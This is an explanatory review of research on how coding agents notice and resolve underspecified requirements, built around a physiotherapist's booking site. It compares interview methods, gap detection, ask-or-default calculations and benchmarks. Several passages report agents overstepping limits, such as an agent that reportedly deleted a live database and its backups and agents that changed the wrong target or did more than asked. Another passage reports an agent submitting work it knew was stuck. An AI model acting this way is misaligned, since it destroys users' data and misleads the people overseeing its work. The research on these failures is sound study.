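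Shen and colleagues tested single questions instead of whole interviews. They gave GPT-4o a passage from their interviews and had it write the next question. Raters saw no significant difference between its questions and those of the human interviewers in relevance, clarity or how informative an answer they would encourage. The researchers then named a specific mistake to avoid, and had both the model and an analyst write a better question. Raters preferred the model's version in 87 of 128 pairs. They also rated it higher for relevance (4.4 against 3.5 out of 5), with smaller advantages in clarity and informativeness. However, this second test compared the model with only one analyst, and no interviewee answered the questions, so the ratings don't show whether the model's questions would draw out more informative answers.

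If structured interviews work best for people, a model might also benefit from a plan. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, built one as an "experience ontology", a tree of topics for an interviewer to consider. Its three main branches are interaction, content and style. These divide into subjects such as search, and each subject divides into details to settle, such as how to sort the results. A language model fills in the tree by reading descriptions of similar applications. Before the interview, the system ranks the topics by relevance to the user's request. After each answer, it ranks them again, drops any the user has rejected, and asks about the top one.

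They tested the system, OntoAgent, on 101 requests for web applications. The simulated user was a language model that played the customer and knew the full requirements. The score was the share of unstated requirements that the interviewer uncovered. GPT-5.1 found 13% with no special method, 38% and 39% with Korn's two instructions, 52% with Shen's list of mistakes, and 69% with the ontology. Korn's instructions did much worse here than with the students, even though the model was newer. The scoring differs, but one likely reason is that this test counts only what the request left out.

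OntoAgent's gain over Shen's method is less impressive than it first appears, because nearly all of it comes from requirements about appearance. OntoAgent found 55% of the unstated requirements of this kind, compared with 17% for Shen's method. For interaction the figures were 74% and 70%, and for content 64% and 65%. A checklist prompts the model to ask about matters such as colours, which hardly need a question. The researchers also built the tree from the training part of the same collection that supplied the test cases, so its topics were likely to suit the test.

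Dropping rejected topics saves time, but it relies heavily on the user's first answer. If the user says people don't need to log in, OntoAgent drops all remaining questions about logging in. A physiotherapist might well say this because her older patients forget passwords, without realizing that she has also decided how the site will protect their records.

Jin and colleagues also had six students with software engineering backgrounds play the salon and resort owners. The students rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.9 out of 7 and the next-best system's at 5.1. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and these students knew what a good requirements interview looks like.

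### Finding what nobody said

A model can also work on what people have already written or said. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) asked 26 software engineering students and professionals to each write five user stories for a new programming tool. User stories are one-sentence requirements that name a user, a goal and a reason. GPT-4o then rewrote the 130 stories using what the participants had reported about their background, and the participants judged the results.

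They generally found the new versions clearer and closer to what they had meant. In 43% of cases, the revision added something important that they had not stated. They saw an error in only 7 revisions, or 5%. The ten more experienced participants reported six of those errors across 50 revisions, while the other sixteen reported one across 80. As Mircea and colleagues suggest, the experienced participants were probably better at noticing errors, though the model may instead have made fewer for the less experienced group. A non-programmer may therefore approve a polished version of her own request without noticing its errors.

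The most realistic evidence comes from eSentire, a cybersecurity company where staff trained in elicitation held twelve interviews of about an hour with analysts, managers and directors about their daily work. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts and a list of the company's software tools. The model first extracted the requirements people had stated. At its best setting it missed none of them, but 27% of what it listed was not a real request. In two-thirds of these errors, someone had mentioned doing a task by hand and the model treated this as a request to automate it.

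It then proposed 104 requirements that nobody had voiced. For example, team leads spent two hours a month per analyst listening to recorded calls, so the model suggested software to transcribe the calls and check their quality. Two company experts independently judged whether each idea would save time, and on average they said yes to 75% of them. They agreed with each other only moderately, and their most common complaint was a lack of technical detail. Nobody built the proposals to test whether they saved time.

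Saving time is also a narrow test of whether people need something. The analysts might not welcome software that screens all their calls. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an unstated requirement does not yet cover ethics, law or whether the people affected would accept it. A coding agent could use the same method to offer the physiotherapist a waiting list she had never thought of. But if it built every improvement it could infer, it might also replace the phone call in which she asks Mr Novak about his shoulder, a call she may want to keep.

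## How an agent notices that a request leaves something open

Unless an interviewer suspects that the rule for appointment lengths is less simple than it sounds, he won't ask why the physiotherapist mentioned Mr Novak's shoulder. A coding agent without that suspicion starts building, and an open requirement doesn't produce an error message that would stop it. The agent writes code for twenty-minute slots and the code runs, so the site now has a rule that nobody chose.

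### How often models notice unaided

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested whether agents notice that a request is missing a lot of information. The study used SWE-bench Verified, 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects that human reviewers had judged complete enough to work from. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary that kept the technical terms but dropped most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. Each agent then received either the full report or the summary, and was told it could ask questions if anything was unclear. Ideally, an agent would ask questions only when given a summary.

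Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) was the most accurate, but still asked no questions about 44% of the summaries. Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024) asked none about 81% of them, and Claude Haiku 3.5 (October 2024) asked none about 97%. Qwen3 Coder (July 2025), which fixes such problems about as well as Sonnet 4, never asked a question. Newer models have superseded all of these.

Telling a model to ask when something is unclear only helps if the model can tell what is unclear. Firmer instructions helped some models and not others. When told that asking questions was critical to success, Sonnet 4 missed only 18% of the summaries and asked needlessly about roughly 3% of the full reports. Given the same instruction, Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) asked about almost everything, including 93% of the full reports. Qwen3 Coder still asked no questions.

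In a separate experiment, the agents had to ask questions, and GPT-4o played a user who knew the full report. Sonnet 4 scored 89% as high as it did with full reports, and Llama scored 54% as high as it did with them. These percentages overstate what the questions contributed, because the agents would have solved some of the problems without asking, but asking still raised scores by as much as 74% over working from the summary alone.

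The gap in the physiotherapist's request may be harder to notice. A problem report without an error message looks incomplete to any programmer, but her sentence about booking appointments reads like a finished request.

### Writing several programs and comparing them

An agent can look for gaps without having to suspect one, by doing the task several times and checking whether the results differ. This idea goes back to ClarifyGPT, a method that Mu and colleagues published in 2024. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, describe and reproduce the procedure:

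1. The model writes several programs from the same request.
2. The system runs them all on the same inputs and groups the programs that give the same outputs.
3. If every program falls into one group, the system treats the request as clear and delivers one of the programs.
4. If there are several groups, the model writes a question about how they differ. The system adds the user's answer to the request and starts again.

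Suppose an agent writes ten versions of the physiotherapist's booking site, then tests each with the same log-ins, bookings and cancellations. The results might look like this.

| Open matter | What the ten programs do | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Six allow it at any time; four refuse on the day itself | A disagreement |
| Double bookings | Seven refuse a second patient at ten o'clock; three accept one | A disagreement, if an input tries it |
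| Length of appointments | All ten use the same length for every patient | Nothing |
| Access to records | All ten show a patient's appointments to anyone who requests that patient's page | Nothing |

The method works well for cancellation. Her sentence doesn't indicate which rule she wants, both rules are common in programs of this kind, and they give different results as soon as a test patient tries to cancel on the morning of an appointment. The agent can then ask her.

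Comparing the ten programs fails for access to records because the comparison detects only differences, and all ten lack the check. The result would be the same if all ten had it. When the programs agree, the agent therefore cannot tell whether they all meet a hidden requirement or all miss it.

All ten programs could easily omit the same check, because one model wrote them all from one sentence. Even if three of them did protect the records, the comparison would reveal this only if a test logged in as one patient and requested another's page. The model may not think of that test if it did not think of the check.

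### How often programs agree on the wrong answer

Richter and Papadakis measured how common this is. In one of their examples, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Every program Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote returned the largest number of any kind, but the person who set the task wanted the largest whole number. Because the programs agreed, an agent using this method would not have asked which one the person wanted.

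One study tested Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B (both April 2025), all since superseded, on 378 small Python exercises whose descriptions had been deliberately rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote ten programs per exercise. All ten behaved identically in 50 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the type of rewriting. In 23 to 55% of cases, all ten behaved identically and were wrong, compared with roughly 10% for the original descriptions.

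Disagreement is still a signal of vagueness, since the programs differed more on average when the descriptions were vague. In a simulated conversation, asking questions raised GPT-4.1 mini's success on the ambiguous exercises from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% when it had the original descriptions.

Writing more programs helps a little. Going from 10 to 25 reduced wrong agreement on the original exercises from 11.1% to 8.5%, at two and a half times the cost. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take about 300 programs to bring the risk of missing another interpretation below 1%, with 95% confidence. Few people would pay to generate 300 versions of a booking site, and even that many would not help if the model almost never wrote the missing check.

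A user's answer can also make the programs agree without making them right. After one question, the share of rewritten exercises on which the programs agreed but were wrong rose to between 37 and 77%. The questions concern whatever the programs differ over, which may be minor. The physiotherapist might answer a question about same-day cancellations, see the agent finish confidently, and conclude that it has been careful about everything else.

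These rates probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary features. The experiment counts a program as wrong if it differs from the original exercise, even when the rewritten description no longer contains any clue to the original. For example, it counts returning the largest number of any kind as wrong, though that is a sensible reading of the description. The physiotherapist's request is different, because nobody could sensibly read it as meaning that strangers should see her patients' records.

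### Starting from the questions

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConTra*, turn the procedure around. Their method, published in October 2026, has the model think of questions first and then uses programs to find out which ones matter:

1. The model lists possible questions in several rounds, stopping when two rounds in a row add nothing new or it reaches a set limit. It gives each question two plausible answers.
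2. It removes questions that do not affect what the program must do, and questions that the request already answers. To remove one as answered, it has to cite the words that settle it.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that follow one answer and three that follow the other, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as typical of an answer if at least two of its three programs produce it. The question survives if the two answers lead to different typical outputs on at least one input.
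4. It asks the surviving questions one at a time, up to a limit, and considers after each reply which of the others still need asking.

The two-out-of-three rule deals with another weakness of ClarifyGPT. When programs differ only because one of them has a bug, ClarifyGPT asks the user about something the request did not leave open.

ConTra could also find the gap in access to records that the ten booking sites did not reveal. If the list includes the question "Can one patient see another's appointments?", the model has to write three programs for "yes" and three for "no". The two sets will behave differently when one test patient requests another's page, even though every program written from the original sentence would have lacked the check.

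The model still has to think of the question in the first step. It could also drop the question in the second, reasonably deciding that the physiotherapist settled it by writing that patients can see "their" past appointments. That interpretation would be correct, but nothing in the method ensures that the finished site follows it.

Fang and colleagues tested ConTra on ClarifyCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, each with a list of the questions an agent should ask. They averaged the results over GPT-5 mini (August 2025) and three models from 2026, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. With at most five questions per task, agents using ConTra asked 38% of the listed questions, and 45% of the questions they asked were on the list. Agents using ClarifyGPT asked 28% of the listed questions, and 17% of their questions were on the list. Agents that were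 just told to ask when necessary asked 19% of the listed questions, and 42% of their questions were on the list.

ConTra clearly did better than ClarifyGPT here, but it still left most of the listed questions unasked. It would also be hard to apply to larger software. The tests used Python programs whose outputs a computer can easily compare, but two versions of a whole booking site will differ in hundreds of ways, from the wording of buttons to the order of a list. An agent would probably have to apply the method to one rule at a time, such as who may open a record.

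### Giving the job to a second agent

An agent writing code is trying to finish a task, and developers have mostly trained agents to do this without help. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) therefore split the work between two agents. One explores the project and edits the code, while an "intent agent" follows the record of that work and looks only for missing information. When the intent agent finds a gap, the system asks the user.

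*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026, revised June 2026) tested this on a version of SWE-bench Verified with details removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 54.8% of the problems when it could not ask questions, 61.2% when a single agent could ask, 69.4% with the intent agent, and 70.4% with full descriptions. Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model since superseded, fixed 61.6% with a single agent, 69.4% with the intent agent, and 72.8% with full descriptions.

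Kimi asked questions on about 87% of the tasks, nearly nine each time, but did no better than Sonnet, which asked on about 69%, around three each time. The intent agent also led Sonnet to ask earlier. When Sonnet worked as a single agent, 44% of its questions came late in the work, when it had probably already built on its guesses. With the intent agent, 85% came in the early and middle stages. A late question also burdens the user, because her answer may require the agent to rebuild something she has already tried out and liked.

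The intent agent may not do as well for the physiotherapist, for two reasons. First, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) does not use SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorized many of its problems. A model that remembers a fix needs fewer details from the user, so an agent may look better at filling gaps than it would be on a new request. Second, Fang and colleagues also ran the method on their own tasks, where it asked only 24% of the listed questions, not much more than with a plain instruction. The intent agent may need to examine a large project and a long record of work, which a new booking site does not have.

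A simpler variation keeps one agent but separates two kinds of doubt. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the model to judge its confidence in its next action separately from its uncertainty about the request, and reports better results than existing methods on several tests. The distinction is useful because an agent can know how to build a "cancel" button without knowing whether the physiotherapist wants one. If it reports only its overall confidence, its certainty about how to build the button can easily hide its uncertainty about whether to build it.

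### Looking at the project before asking

An agent can fill some gaps in a request by looking at the existing project. In the Ambig-SWE experiments, the Claude Sonnet models explored the project's files first, then asked roughly four questions about what they could not find there. Qwen3 Coder asked about six questions without exploring first and got roughly the same amount of information. DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) also asked before looking, and its questions were often too technical for the simulated user to answer.

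An agent can also find gaps by looking at the project that it would miss from the request alone. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) questions to answer from databases, after removing or obscuring information it needed. It asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and try out queries, but only 11% when it had just the request. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in motor races sounds complete until the agent finds a column of durations and no rule for which ones are quick.

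On the first day, the physiotherapist has no project for an agent to inspect, though she might upload a blank intake form. Weeks later, when she asks to add her Tuesday back-pain class, the agent can find the rule in the code that limits each appointment to one patient and ask whether it should still apply to individual appointments.

But by then the code also contains the agent's own guesses. An agent that finds twenty-minute slots in the database may assume that the owner chose them and not ask, even if the agent set them as a default weeks earlier. To avoid this, the agent could keep a note in the project of which rules the owner confirmed and which ones it chose for her, and read that note before relying on the code.

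### Whether agents know when they need help

HiL-Bench, the source of the pit-stop example, tests whether agents recognize gaps as they work. Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built 300 tasks, half of them database questions and half changes to existing software. Each task has three to five gaps, which they call blockers. A blocker can be a missing value, an ambiguous phrase or a contradiction between two instructions. The agents could ask a simulated human questions. It gave the missing information only if the question was about a blocker, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

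The models tested were GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all from early 2026. When given all the information, they completed 86 to 91% of the database tasks and 67 to 85% of the software tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they completed only 5 to 39% of the database tasks and 1 to 9% of the software tasks.

The collapse makes the agents look less able than they are, because an agent got no credit for a task unless it resolved every blocker. Even so, no model asked about more than 36% of the blockers in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution without detecting the gap. If they are right, requesting a booking site is risky, because models have been trained on many of them and have a usual solution for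 almost everything.

An agent can notice a gap and still not act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, Opus 4.6 recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

All four of these models are now out of date, and newer ones do much better. In the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 led in December 2026 with a score of 80, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77 and Grok 4.7 with 76. Opus 4.6 has 38, and GPT-5.3-Codex has 4. These scores aren't directly comparable to the April percentages, but the improvement within the ranking is large enough that it is no longer accurate to say leading agents cannot tell when they need help.

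Some of the improvement may be specific to the test, since two-thirds of its tasks are public and developers can practise on similar ones. The test also covers only blockers that prevent the agent from completing the task correctly and have a single definite answer that the simulated human knows. By contrast, a booking site can appear to work without the check on patient records, and the owner may not know that there is a question to answer.

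### How often agents ask in real use

The best figures from outside the laboratory come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with the company's own agent, Claude Code. The sessions date from late 2025 and early 2026 and used models that Anthropic has since replaced. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did.

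This fits an agent that has some sense of its own uncertainty, but it does not show that the agent asked good questions. Researchers who remove a detail from a task know what the agent should ask about, but nobody has a list of the missing details in a real session. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers.

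Claude classified the reasons for the pauses and found that only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, and some of those choices presumably settled open requirements too. Of the remaining pauses, 21% of the total were to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 12% to request passwords or other access, and 11% to get approval for an action.

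Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude therefore made roughly 30% of the decisions about what to do, and the figures do not show how many of those the user would have wanted to make. The figures probably also omit some of the most important decisions, because a model listed the decisions from the record of each session. If neither the physiotherapist nor the agent thought about who can open a patient's page, the record contains no decision to count.

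## When to ask and when to choose a default

When an agent notices an open requirement, it has to decide whether to ask the user about it or choose a default. The physiotherapist's booking site has dozens of open requirements, and she would lose patience long before the agent had asked about them all. The agent can compare asking with guessing by using a measure from decision theory called the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if the agent gets an answer before it acts.

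### What an answer is worth

With the cost of the question included, the calculation is:

> value of asking = best expected outcome with the answer − best expected outcome without it − cost of asking

To calculate the first term, the agent works out the best thing to build for each answer the user might give, then averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The second term is the expected result of building the agent's best guess. The third term is the time and attention the question takes.

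In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) use the first two terms but limit the number of questions instead of subtracting a cost. They trace the idea to Eric Horvitz. His 1999 principles for software that shares control with its user include allowing for uncertainty about the user's goals and using dialogue to resolve the most important uncertainties, taking its cost into account. In 2018, Rao and Daumé applied similar reasoning to posts on the question-and-answer network StackExchange, ranking possible clarifying questions by how useful the likely answers would be. A ranking identifies the best question, but the agent also needs a cost to decide whether to ask it.

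The cancellation rule illustrates this, using invented numbers. Suppose the agent's default, that patients can cancel at any time, has a 0.4 chance of being wrong, and that correcting it later would take the physiotherapist 30 minutes. She would spend most of that time noticing the problem, explaining it, and telling patients who have already read the old rule. If the agent guesses, she therefore loses 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes on average.

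Asking takes 1 minute. She may misread the question or forget an exception, so her answer is right 95% of the time, and the expected loss from a wrong answer is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes. Asking therefore saves her an expected 12 − 1.5 − 1 = 9.5 minutes.

Suppose the agent is choosing between blue and green, with a 0.5 chance of picking the wrong one, and a change takes 2 minutes. Guessing takes the user an average of 0.5 × 2 = 1 minute. Asking takes 1 minute for the question, plus an average of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 minutes for the chance that the answer is wrong. Asking therefore takes 0.1 minutes longer than guessing.

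When the agent follows the answer, both calculations use the formula (*p* − *e*) × *R* − *c* for the gain from asking, where *p* is the chance that the default is wrong, *e* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *R* is the effort of rework and *c* is the effort of asking.

| Open matter | Default wrong | Answer wrong | Rework | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rule | 0.4 | 0.05 | 30 min | 9.5 min |
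| Blue or green | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 min | −0.1 min |
| One of two database designs she has never heard of | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 min | −1 min |
| Whether strangers may read patients' records | The agent keeps them apart whatever she says | | | −1 min |

In the third row, the physiotherapist can only guess, so her answer gives the agent no information and asking only wastes time. Replacing a default that is right 60% of the time with her guess would raise the expected rework from 12 minutes to 15. An agent should therefore consider how likely she is to know before it follows her answer.

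In the last row, the best program is the same whatever she answers, so the first two terms of the formula cancel and the agent should build the protection without asking. It may still need to ask whether the receptionist can read treatment notes, because that answer changes which program it should build.

The agent needs only rough estimates. If a wrong default would take 30 minutes to rework, the question about cancellation is worth asking whenever the default has more than about an 8% chance of being wrong. Pranav M R and colleagues note that a question can also be worth asking because of the questions it leads to. The answer to "Do you ever treat several people at once?" may not settle how the calendar should work, but if it is yes, the agent knows to ask how many places her back-pain class has.

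Estimating the probabilities is harder. An agent could get the 0.4 by comparing ten versions of the site and finding that four restrict cancellation. But that share reflects how the model writes booking sites, which may differ from how this practice works. The share would also be zero for a check that all ten versions lack, so the formula only helps an agent choose among doubts it already has.

### Costs that minutes do not capture

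Pranav M R and colleagues define the value of an outcome as its value to the user, so harm to anyone else counts only if the user cares about it or it also harms the user. If the booking site exposes Mr Novak's diagnosis, the physiotherapist might spend an afternoon on the problem, but he can never make the diagnosis private again. There is no obvious way to weigh her time against his privacy. It seems better to require every version of the site to protect privacy, and to use the formula only to choose among those versions.

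An estimate of rework also applies only if there is something left to rework. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that year at PocketOS, a company that ran a system used by car-rental businesses. An agent was reportedly working on a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it deleted the company's live database and the backups. If a mistake like that meant 2,000 hours of extra work, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it would be as bad, on average, as guessing the cancellation rule. No agent can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000, so a fixed rule to confirm before deleting real data is safer than calculating the risk.

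Finally, each question burdens the user more than the one before. Suppose the first uses up 1 minute's worth of the physiotherapist's time and goodwill, the second 2, and so on. By the eleventh, even a question as useful as the one about cancellations is no longer worth asking. The answers may also get worse. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but a user who has already approved forty is probably not reading the next one closely.

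### Whether agents ask more when more is at stake

The formula gives an agent more reason to ask when it is less sure what the user wants and when a mistake would be more serious. Ji and colleagues tested both factors with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 maintenance tasks such as deleting an old branch of a project's code or undoing a release. They based each task on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

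They then worded each task in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 instructions. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the thing to change, and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared, live one, but the correct action stayed the same. They ran the tasks on five combinations of three coding agents (OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex) and three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4). None of these models is now a leading one.

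When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 56 to 68% of cases, depending on the combination. Because the agents often did not act, these errors occurred in 27 to 46% of all runs. The error rate depended most on how precisely the instruction identified its target. When the instruction gave an exact name, 68% of actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 9% when it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one".

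The stakes made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, the combination that asked most often, asked in 42% of low-stakes runs and 47% of high-stakes ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that danger alone doesn't give an agent an obvious question to ask, the way an ambiguous name does ("which branch?").

The 9% overstates how badly the agents performed, because the vaguest references fitted several objects and no agent could have identified the right one without asking. Ji and colleagues had also switched off the confirmation steps that many people use. But the agents could have asked, and some hardly ever did. OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs and asked in under 2%.

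The physiotherapist could easily give an instruction like these. "Delete the old appointments" might mean past appointments, cancelled ones, or the invented ones used for testing. While the site contains only invented patient records, a wrong guess does almost no harm. A month after launch, it could destroy real treatment records, and these results give little reason to expect the agent to be much more careful then.

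In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with rules that the user leaves unstated. They removed or blurred one kind of information at a time in 48 tasks: the goal, the context needed to reach it, or the constraints, such as which data the agent may open. Five models from 2026 attempted every version in each of four harnesses.

Without a clear goal, the agents completed only 14% of runs, compared with 77% when they had full instructions. Without the constraints, they still completed 77.5%, but they respected the missing constraints in only 4.7% of runs, compared with 98.7% when the instructions stated them. Some of this drop was inevitable, because nobody had told the agents about the constraints. But the agents also seldom asked, which matters more for the physiotherapist. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would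 have raised success by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the constraints were missing.

This is probably because a missing goal gets in the way of the work, while a missing constraint, like most hidden requirements, does not.

Doing well with complete instructions also did not predict doing well with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two most successful models with full instructions, but came fourth and fifth out of five, on average, when something was missing. Luna is the model that Replit's paying subscribers start with. However, Huang and colleagues did not test Replit's harness, and the harness makes a big difference. Agents in one of the four harnesses they tested asked questions in about 27% of the incomplete runs, while agents in the other three asked in 9 to 11%.

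### The cost of asking too much

A model can also ask too many questions. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the balance between asking too little and asking too much in ordinary question answering and product search. Each test starts with an ambiguous request, such as a question about a contestant who could be a man or a woman. A simulated user has one meaning in mind, and the model may ask up to five questions before it answers.

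The model earns 1 point for the right meaning and 0 for a wrong one. It loses points for the amount of text it produces and for mistakes such as asking irrelevant questions or continuing to ask once the meaning is clear. Ta and colleagues call the difference between its score and that of a reference planner the model's "regret". The planner is a program that works from a list of the possible meanings and the questions that would separate them.

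They also divide the regret by how much asking could have helped. A score of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did only as well as if it had answered immediately. A score above 1 means it would have done better without asking anything.

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both found the right meaning about 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 asked 1.2 questions on average and scored 0.58 (lower is better), while Scout asked 2.1 and scored 0.97, so Scout's questions achieved almost nothing overall. K2-Think V2 was right 74% of the time but scored far worse, at 8.75. It asked about four questions per request and produced so much text that the penalty was several times the reward for a right answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 0.56, which was still closer to the score for answering immediately than to the planner's. All of these models have newer successors.

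Questions were less useful when the simulated user gave vague replies. Qwen 3.5 Flash went from asking about one question per request to two, but it was right slightly less often and its score worsened from 0.75 to 0.96. In product search, where the model had to find out what someone wanted to buy, asking questions was not noticeably better than recommending something immediately for any of the three models tested. Product search is the closest of these tests to the physiotherapist's case because it depends on preferences, and she may not have clear ones until she sees the site.

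These scores don't transfer directly to software. A wrong answer loses 1 point whatever its consequences, and Ta and colleagues accept that extra confirmation may be right when the stakes are high. The scoring also includes a penalty for how much the model writes, but none for how hard the user has to work. "How long must you keep records?" is a short question, but the physiotherapist could need an hour of searching to answer it.

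### Choosing a default she can live with

Most open requirements are not worth a question, so the agent has to choose for the physiotherapist. The best default is often the option she most likely wants, but not when one mistake would do much more harm than another. Suppose the site can either erase a cancelled appointment or keep it and mark it as cancelled, and there is an 80% chance that she would prefer a clean calendar. If the agent keeps the appointments and she wants them gone, clearing them takes 2 minutes. If it erases them and she needs them to charge for missed sessions, she might spend an hour working out what happened. The expected time lost is 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes for erasing them and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 minutes for keeping them. The agent should keep them, even though she would probably have chosen to erase them.

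An agent can also make its defaults easier to undo. It can put the cancellation deadline on a settings page where she can change it, instead of in the code, and it can save a copy of the site before each large change. It's also better to start with access closed, because she can open a page to more people at any time, but closing it later doesn't help if strangers have already read it.

A default is much less risky if the owner knows about it. Suppose the agent tells the physiotherapist its cancellation rule, which takes her 0.2 minutes to read. If the rule is wrong, she notices 80% of the time and corrects it in 3 minutes, before any patient has relied on it. Otherwise the mistake takes up the full 30 minutes. With a 40% chance that the rule is wrong, the expected time is 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 30), or about 3.6 minutes. Asking would have taken 2.5 minutes and a silent guess an expected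 12, so telling her gets most of the benefit of asking without holding up the work.

Telling the user which defaults the agent chose only helps if she reads and understands the message. The agent should write "Patients can cancel online until 24 hours before their appointment, and after that they have to ring you" rather than "Cancellation window set to 24h", which is easy to skip. The longer version describes something that will happen in her practice, so she can tell whether it is right. The agent should also keep the list short and start with the assumptions that would do the most harm if wrong, since she won't search through forty items for the important one.

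### Remembering what she chose

Preferences often carry over from one task to another. If the physiotherapist has chosen e-mail for appointment reminders, she will probably want e-mail again when she later adds a waiting list. An agent that remembers her choices and corrections can ask her fewer questions, and she has to correct a wrong guess only once.

*Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether models can learn a user's habits from earlier sessions. In one example, "normalize" could refer to two ways of rescaling numbers, but the user always means the same one. The researchers simulated users who left out information in consistent ways, then gave 12 models new, ambiguous programming exercises from those users, with either no history or five earlier sessions from the same user.

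Having the history raised the share of exercises that models solved in their first reply, without asking anything, by an average of 15.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the most, from 24% to 60%. The share that models solved within eight turns rose by only 6.8 points, so the history mainly shortened conversations.

Much of this gain may have had little to do with information about the user. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same number of sessions from other people, its first-reply success rose from 2% to 29%, compared with 31% when it had the user's own sessions. GLM-5.2 benefited more from the user's own history. It succeeded 19% of the time with no history, 35% with other people's and 47% with the user's. Examples of how similar conversations ended seem to help a model guess, whoever had them. For a booking site, the usual practice in other clinics might be a better guide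 than anything the physiotherapist has said before.

First-reply success also depends on how the agent stores its memories. With mem0, a general-purpose memory system that extracts and retrieves facts, GPT-5.5's rate was 12%, far below what it achieved by reading the old sessions in full. Xu and colleagues raised the rate to 44% by adding a step in which a model checks whether the history settles the new request. If it does, the model identifies the most informative session. If not, the model notes what remains unclear so that the agent can ask.

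The researchers gave the simulated users fixed habits, which made them more predictable than real people, and the tasks were short Python exercises. Real preferences change, and they may apply less widely than they appear to. If the physiotherapist hires a colleague who sees new patients for an hour, a remembered rule of forty minutes will be wrong for the colleague's calendar. The agent should tell her when it reuses an old answer, as it would with any other default.

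### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on guesses about what the user wants, and check those guesses with the user where that makes sense.

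OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two related principles added to the Model Spec in September 2025. An agent should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, like a consultant working under a contract. It should also prefer reversible approaches, and minimize and disclose irreversible actions. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in August 2026, but its summary of the changes does not mention clarifying questions.

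*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the spec's guidelines. Guidelines rank last in OpenAI's order of authority, below instructions from developers and users. A platform that wants every customer to see a preview within a minute can therefore presumably tell the model not to ask questions first.

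Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) leaves more to the model's judgement. It says Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Because waiting for a person can cause significant delays on long autonomous tasks, it says Claude should try to find a way to ask while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. It says a pause is most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

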